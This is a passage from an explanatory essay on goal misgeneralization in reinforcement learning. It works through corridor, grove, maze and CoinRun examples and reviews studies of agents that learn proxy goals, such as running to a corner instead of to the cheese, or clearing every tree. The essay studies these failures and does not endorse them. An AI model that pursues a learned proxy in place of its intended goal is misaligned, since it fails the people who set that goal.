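For example, suppose a learner in a corridor considers three rules for where the reward is. It assigns probability 0.05 to "at the coin", 0.45 to "at cell 9" and 0.5 to "at cell 1". Before training, if the coin is at cell 1, the reward is there with probability 0.55, so the learner goes left from cell 5. Training with the coin at cell 9 rules out "at cell 1" and leaves the other two rules with probabilities 0.1 and 0.9. If the coin is then at cell 1, the learner goes right. Its preference changed in a state it had never visited because its prior links the states. This happens even if the learner keeps every probability and value in a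 table.

When the learner finds no reward at cell 9, it rules out "at cell 9" as well and goes back for the coin, reaching it in 12 steps instead of 4. Its error is a false belief, which it corrects during the run. Standard algorithms don't learn to correct themselves this way. Ghosh and colleagues trained a deep Q-learner to guess what a picture showed, with a penalty of 1 for each wrong guess. When its first guess on a new picture was wrong, it repeated that guess at every step.

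Suppose two labels have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 of being correct. Trying the likelier one first and then the other takes 1.1 guesses on average. Without memory, the best policy chooses each label with a probability proportional to the square root of its chance of being correct, which is 75% and 25% of the time. This takes 1.6 guesses on average. Always choosing the likelier label never succeeds in the 10% of cases where the other label is correct.

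### An agent that keeps learning

An agent that never stops learning can still misgeneralize for a long time. Shah and colleagues showed this in a grid world where a neural-network agent earned rewards for chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more of them were left. There was no separate test phase. At first the agent acted at random and rarely chopped, so there were usually ten trees. As it got better at chopping, it cut down all the trees in most of the 256 copies of the world it was acting in, and then earned almost nothing for a long time. Eventually it learned to leave the trees alone when six or fewer remained.

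The accompanying post, *How hard was it to find the examples of goal misgeneralization?*, argues that we can treat every action as a test, with all earlier experience as training. A commenter objected that the tree agent's failure was one of capability, since a simple learner has to make a mistake once to learn from it. Learning this way works only if the mistake is reversible. If the trees could never grow back, the agent would have no chance to use what it had learned.

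A smaller example separates the effect of sharing from the effect of inexperience. Suppose a grove has room for two trees, and felling one earns a reward of 1. When one tree is left, waiting a step earns 0 but lets a second tree grow, while felling the last tree ends growth permanently. With γ at 0.9, waiting in that state is worth about 4.7 and felling is worth 1.

Suppose a tabular Q-learner starts with every entry at zero, breaks ties at random, and uses α = 0.5. After it fells the first tree, its entry for felling with two trees standing is 0.5. It has never been in the one-tree state, so it is equally likely to fell the last tree or wait. If it waits, its entry for waiting there rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225, and from then on it always waits when one tree is left.

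A linear Q-learner with one weight for "fells a tree" and another for "fells the last tree" could represent the right policy by making the second weight strongly negative. But after it fells the first tree, the weights are 0.5 and 0, so it prefers felling the last tree to waiting. The tabular learner has an even chance of destroying the grove, but the linear learner is certain to destroy it because it applies what it learned with two trees to the state with one.

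If the trees did grow back, a tabular agent could still keep making the same mistake. After it first felled the last tree, its table would have a value of 0.5 for felling that tree and 0 for waiting. It would then clear the grove every time until it happened to try waiting. This behavior would come from training and look like pursuit of the proxy "fell trees as fast as possible". However, the agent would be acting on too little experience of a state it had already visited, a case the numbered argument doesn't cover.

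### The version that survives

A weaker thesis still holds. For an agent to misgeneralize its goal in a new situation, some component must share learning between that situation and the ones it trained in. That component might be a value function, a policy, a reward model, a map, the rule that assigns states to table rows, a distance measure or a prior.

The proof extends the earlier argument about changing a table's training reward. If no component shares anything with the new situation, a different reward would not have changed the agent's choice there, as long as the situation stayed out of training.

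This claim is much weaker than saying that goal misgeneralization requires a neural network. An agent that uses a table with 400 rows, a memory with eight entries or a planner with two reward weights can also pursue a wrong target in new situations.

A sceptic might object that the thesis now amounts only to the claim that generalizing wrongly requires generalizing. This is partly true, because the thesis relies heavily on the premise that the behaviour must come from training. But it still has consequences that aren't obvious from the definition. Without sharing, neither a larger table nor any amount of extra training in the same states can produce a learned proxy in a new state. The theorem of Young and colleagues indicates that adding a fully tabular map doesn't help either.

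The thesis also shows that the theory of tabular learning gives little assurance about new situations. According to *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022), many problems in reinforcement learning assume that the agent will encounter only states it encountered in training. Under that assumption, the 400-row table and the 160,000-row table are equally good. To tell them apart, we have to move the goal and check whether training has changed the row that the agent uses.

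## Why sharing makes misgeneralization possible but not certain

Sharing lets training change what an agent does in a new situation, but the change can be better, worse, or useless for any goal. Goal misgeneralization requires three further conditions. Some policy must score well in training but pursue a proxy afterwards. The learner must arrive at that policy rather than another that scores about as well. The agent's skills must also still work in the new situation.

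### Does a misgeneralizing policy exist?

Abdel Sadek and colleagues give exact conditions under which such a policy exists. Let α be the probability of a distinguishing layout in training and β its probability in deployment. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and in every distinguishing layout at least one policy that is best for the proxy falls more than C short of the best possible return on the intended goal. Suppose also that training accepts any policy whose average return is within ε of the best. If α ≤ ε, training can accept a policy that, in deployment, does as well as possible on the proxy but falls more than βC short on the intended goal.

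The proof builds the policy one layout at a time. In each distinguishing layout, it picks a policy that is best for the proxy and costs more than C on the intended goal. In every other layout, it picks any policy that is best for the proxy, which by definition is also best for the intended goal. The combined policy can therefore lose return only in distinguishing layouts. These have a total probability of α and can't cost more than 1 each, so

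training return ≥ best training return − α

and the loss is within the accepted margin. In deployment, the same choices lose more than C with probability β.

For example, suppose the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training mazes, ε is 0.01, and a perfect mouse earns 0.9 in every maze. A mouse that always runs to the corner, and never comes across the cheese elsewhere, earns 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891 in training, only 0.009 below the best. If the cheese is away from the corner in every maze after training, this mouse earns 0 instead of 0.9.

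The proof constructs its policy much as a programmer might fill in a table, so the theorem applies to tables too. But the proof gives no reason why a tabular learner would arrive at that policy. A tabular learner learns to get the cheese in the distinguishing mazes it visits often enough.

Many other policies pass the same training test. The proof requires only that no return is below 0, so a mouse that stood still whenever the cheese was away from the corner would also come within 0.01 of the best training return, as would a perfect mouse. Which of these policies a learner ends up with depends on how it learns.

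Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove that training to minimize worst-case regret rules out the bad policies. Regret is the gap between a policy's return in a layout and the best return possible there, and the worst case is the layout an adversary would choose after seeing the policy. Some policy is optimal in every layout, so the smallest worst-case regret is zero. Any policy within ε of that minimum is therefore within ε of the best return in deployment, whichever of the possible layouts deployment contains. If a mouse ignored the cheese, the adversary would choose only mazes where doing so loses the most return.

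This guarantee weakens if the policy can't observe the whole layout, as with the 400-row table that leaves out the goal's position. A table that includes the whole layout can meet the guarantee, but only by learning every layout separately.

### How many exceptions does a network need?

Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained networks with PPO in three kinds of maze on a 13 × 13 grid to find out what they learn in practice. In the first, the cheese was usually in the top-left corner. In the second, it was usually on a dish, and the proxy goal was to reach the dish. The third was a version of Keys and Chests, with 3 keys and 10 chests in ordinary mazes and 10 keys and 3 chests in distinguishing ones. The researchers varied the share of distinguishing mazes in training and tested the agents on distinguishing mazes.

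Ordinary training draws new mazes at random from a fixed mixture. Agents trained this way misgeneralized when fewer than about 10% of the mazes were distinguishing ones in the corner and key versions, or fewer than about 1% in the dish version. These agents remained skilled, doing well in ordinary mazes and reliably reaching the corner or the dish in distinguishing ones.

Training lasted 200 million steps and no run took more than 128, so an agent with 1% exceptions went through about 15,000 or more runs in which the cheese was usually somewhere other than the corner, yet it still learned to run to the corner. In the dish version, agents with 0.1% exceptions gradually stopped misgeneralizing after the first 200 million steps, but with fewer exceptions even 1.5 billion steps were not enough.

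Training that imitates the regret-maximizing adversary did much better in most cases. It stores the mazes in which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return and trains on them more often. In the corner version, all these methods worked when 1% of training mazes were distinguishing. The most powerful method also made small edits to the stored mazes and calculated the best possible return exactly. It was robust in all three versions even when only one training maze in 100,000 was distinguishing.

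These methods have to find an exception before they can repeat it, so they failed when training contained no exceptions and the edits couldn't create any. They also depend on good estimates of regret. The maze-editing method did worse than ordinary training in Keys and Chests when it had to estimate the best possible return from the highest return it had seen. In that environment, agents rarely achieved a high return in a distinguishing maze by luck.

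Choosing mazes with the lowest return instead of the highest regret did not help. The mouse couldn't reach the cheese in about 80% of the mazes the adversary stored, compared with about 18% of ordinary mazes. The agents failed even in ordinary mazes.

How the designer presents the same information to the network also matters. In the dish version, the network received one grid marking the cheese and six identical grids marking the dish. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues reduced the six grids to one, ordinary training became fairly robust even with few exceptions. For a linear learner, six copies of a feature act like one feature √6 times as large. This corresponds to the corridor agent with b at about 2.4, which follows the proxy. A single copy corresponds to b = 1, where the two features tie and a few exceptions can be enough to decide which one the agent follows.

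Langosco and colleagues found that CoinRun agents needed fewer exceptions. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, which was still 2,000 of 100,000, greatly reduced the number of agents that ran past it, and more random placement helped further. Their maze agents also improved as the region where the cheese could appear grew from one square to 16 squares across, though they kept relying on location until the region was quite large. The results from the two studies aren't directly comparable, because the games, images and training settings differ. Both show, however, that agents can keep a proxy that training has contradicted.

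Shah and colleagues report a similar case in a gridworld with apples, shields and monsters. The agent earned 1 for each apple, lost 1 when a monster caught it without a shield, and earned nothing for picking up a shield. They trained one agent in runs of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present, and tested it in runs of 200. After it had destroyed the monsters, it kept collecting useless shields and collected fewer apples than an agent trained in long runs. An agent trained in runs of 100 steps, which had experienced a world without monsters during training, behaved almost exactly like one trained in runs of 200.

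### The network learns the corner first

A maze with random walls is almost always new to the agent, so these experiments don't show what a network does in states it visits repeatedly. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) removed the inner walls. Their mouse moves on an open 11 × 11 grid with 121 × 120 = 14,520 states, few enough for an ordinary table. They instead trained a large convolutional network with REINFORCE.

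Each run began with the mouse on a random square. In the training run they describe in most detail, the cheese was in the top-left corner between a third and two-fifths of the time (the paper gives both figures) and on a random square otherwise. The network didn't improve steadily. It kept one policy for a long time, then changed quickly to a better one:

| Stage | What the mouse does | Estimated complexity |
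|---|---|---|
| Early | Moves up or left at random, wherever the cheese is | 28 |
| Middle | Takes a shortest route to the corner, through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 |
| Late | Takes a shortest route to the cheese | 329 |

The last column gives the estimated local learning coefficient, averaged over 25 networks. This coefficient measures roughly how precisely the parameters must be set for the network to perform as it does. It is low when a large region of nearby settings can produce the same policy. At each change of stage, regret fell sharply and the estimated coefficient rose.

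The middle policy reaches the cheese only if the cheese is neither below the mouse nor to its right, which is true in 4,235 of the 14,520 states (29%). Because the cheese is on a random square in 60% of training runs, the mouse misses it in about 42% of all training runs. It continues to do so for a long stretch of training, in states it has visited many times under the correct reward.

A table with a row for each state wouldn't go through this stage. With the cheese away from the corner, the mouse would start by moving randomly, sometimes find the cheese, and learn from that. But in the network, every success in the corner also makes "up" and "left" more likely when the cheese is elsewhere. The failures do little to counteract this, because a run that ends without cheese has a return of zero and so produces no REINFORCE update.

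The corridor agent with two shared weights and b = 2 shows how sharing can override evidence from visited states. Suppose the coin is to the agent's left in a share *q* of the training runs and to its right in the rest. To keep the calculation simple, let each run last one step, with a reward of 1 for stepping towards the coin and 0 otherwise. Starting from zero weights, the average update is proportional to

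(1 − q)(1, 2) + q(1, −2) = (1, 2 − 4q)

When the coin is on the left, stepping right has the features (−1, 2), so this update changes its score in proportion to

−1 + 2(2 − 4q) = 3 − 8q

The result is positive whenever *q* is below 3/8. The agent therefore begins by learning to step away from a coin on its left, even if more than a third of its training runs reward stepping towards it. With *q* at 0.1, the probability of stepping towards that coin falls from 50% to a little under 20%. By then the agent almost always goes right when the coin is on the right, so runs with the coin there hardly change the weights. The runs with the coin on the left then gradually correct the agent's behavior. In a table with separate preferences for each state, the probability would rise from 50% with the first updates.

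Elliott and colleagues explain the order of the stages with a theory of an idealized Bayesian learner. After *n* runs, this learner favours the policy with the lowest value of

n × regret + λ × log n

where λ is the local learning coefficient. Regret counts for more as *n* grows, but at first a simpler policy can win despite its higher regret. For example, suppose two policies differ by 200 in λ, about the difference between the middle and late stages, and by 0.4 in regret. The simpler one then wins until *n* reaches about 4,200. Elliott and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet worked out how closely gradient descent follows this idealized learner, so the number is only an illustration.

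The idea that training favours simple goals is older. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a 2022 forum post, suggested that a simpler goal fixes fewer parameters, so more parameter settings produce it and training is more likely to find one. A commenter replied that the order in which a network learns things might matter more. The open-grid experiment partly supports both suggestions. The network learned the simpler policies first, but eventually stopped following them when the cheese was away from the corner often enough.

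The stages also depended on how much the agent discounted future rewards and where the cheese was placed during training. Agents that discounted future rewards less sometimes skipped the middle stage. When the cheese was always in the corner, the network learned to seek the corner even if the cheese was later moved. When the cheese was always on a random square, no corner-seeking stage appeared. With a mixture of the two, the agent's goal can depend on when the designer stops training. If Elliott and colleagues had stopped the run in the table early enough, they would have had a mouse that ran to the corner.

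### Colour, shape and the random seed

In the corner experiments, the proxy is obviously simpler than the intended goal. This is less clear in the maze where Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to reach a yellow line and it later preferred a yellow gem to a red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 agents to investigate that preference in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*.

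The original test had a flaw. The program shrank each image before passing it to the network, which made lines invisible about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. A revised test used new objects that stayed visible, pure colours, and a smaller maze of 5 × 5 squares without dead ends. Most agents still preferred the yellow gem to the red line, so the flaw did not fully explain this preference.

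Ramanauskas and Şimşek then trained 100 agents that differed only in the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the mazes it trains on. Most strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, but several had no preference. When they replaced the red line with a green one, many of the same agents preferred the line. A general preference for colour over shape can't explain this, because neither line is yellow.

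A computer image stores red, green and blue separately, and yellow consists of red and green together. The network could therefore learn to find the yellow line by its red component, its green component or both. An agent that relied on red would not detect a green line and would go to the gem. One that relied on green could detect both objects and might choose the line. To test this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 more agents on plain black backgrounds and offered them a red line and a green line. About half chose each. These choices explained 56% of the variation in how strongly the agents preferred the yellow gem to the red line.

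So "go to yellow things" was partly the observer's description of behavior closer to "go to whatever is bright in this component of the image". The choice of component was arbitrary, since both worked equally well in training. A rarer difference appeared among 512 agents that learned to reach a white line, only one of which strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. Testing a single trained network, or even a hundred, could easily miss such a case.

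Brown and Young, whose agents learned to reach coloured shapes, found the opposite of the original preference. Shape influenced their agents' later choices more than colour did. They also fitted a simple model in which an agent's value for an object is a weighted sum of the object's features, each scaled by how readily the network learns it. If the weights start at zero, training on a goal object *g* gives another object *x* a value of

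V(x) = V(g) × K(x, g) / K(g, g)

where K is the gradient kernel of that weighted sum. For example, suppose the goal is a red cross and the model gives shape a scale of 2 and colour a scale of 1. Then K(g, g) is 2² + 1² = 5, a blue cross gets 4/5 of the red cross's value, and a red ring gets 1/5. With the scales reversed, the agent would prefer the ring. The full model also lets training on one feature change the value of another.

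Brown and Young fitted the model to agents trained on one goal, and it predicted the choices of agents trained on two goals in turn better than the alternatives tested. The agents often kept what they learned first. If both goals were red, for instance, the agent came to value red more strongly and learned to value the second goal's shape much less than it otherwise would have. The final preferences depended partly on the order of the goals, although a version of the model that ignored the order predicted choices almost as well. The study used only one random seed per agent, so it doesn't show how much luck contributed to any single agent's preferences.

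### When the skill doesn't carry over

A network that shares parameters across states can also fail to act competently in a new state. For example, the sphere-visiting agent got stuck when Shah and colleagues turned its view upside down.

In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) found that much smaller changes can have this effect. They trained deep Q-learners on Amidar, a video game in which the player avoids five enemies and earns points for each segment of a grid it travels along for the first time. Every game normally starts the same way. When they marked a single segment as already travelled before the start, which left the player slightly closer to finishing the level, the agent's reward fell to about a tenth of its usual level.

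They also tried adding a segment, removing enemies, shifting an enemy along its path and starting the player elsewhere. Filling in segments and moving the player produced the worst results. In those games the agent mostly stood still, and the game often ended before the agent had travelled along any segment. No goal explains this behaviour well, so it is a capability failure.

The value estimates were also wrong. In the normal game the errors were small and went in both directions, but in unfamiliar states the network always overestimated how well it would do. Sharing may have carried the high values of familiar states over to unfamiliar ones without the differences between actions. An agent that expects the same high return from every action has no reason to prefer one, just as it would have none if it used a table whose entries all held the same high value.

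Witty and colleagues say that a tabular Q-learner shouldn't be expected to generalize in any reasonable sense, although with enough exploration it can do well in every state it can reach. They therefore treat states the agent could never have reached during training as the real test of generalization. Their networks often did badly in those states too, so poor behaviour there isn't enough to distinguish a network from a table.

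Agents kept more of their skill when their training was more varied. When each training game began with 50 random moves, they earned nearly twice as much in all the altered games. Training for longer without this variety made generalization slightly worse. *Explore-Go* later argued that experiencing more of the reachable states should help agents even in states they can't reach during training. If the best move is the same against many backgrounds, the network is more likely to learn to ignore the background.

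Later experiments found both kinds of failure. Some of the agents that Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained on yellow lines navigated badly when the test maze contained a blue line, which has neither of the colour components the agents had learned to detect. The decision-tree policy in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* was trained with the goal and the lava in fixed positions, and it got stuck when either one moved. A tree applies each of its rules to many states, so it shares learning between them, but this policy's rules suited only the training arrangement. Before moving anything, the researchers could see from the rules that the policy hadn't learned the general task.

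The maze and CoinRun agents kept their skill after training on huge numbers of different levels. Langosco and colleagues list this diversity as a precondition for goal misgeneralization, because an agent trained without enough diversity tends to memorize sequences of moves that fail elsewhere. The other precondition is that a proxy goal exists. They call the two together "by no means sufficient", because the network may still learn the intended goal.

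Varied walls teach the mouse to find its way through any maze, whichever goal it has learned, but it has a reason to prefer the cheese to the corner only if the cheese moves too. A designer who varies only the walls may turn an agent that would have got stuck into one that runs efficiently to the wrong place. Abdel Sadek and colleagues warn that methods that make an agent's capabilities more robust without correcting its goal could make the outcome worse.
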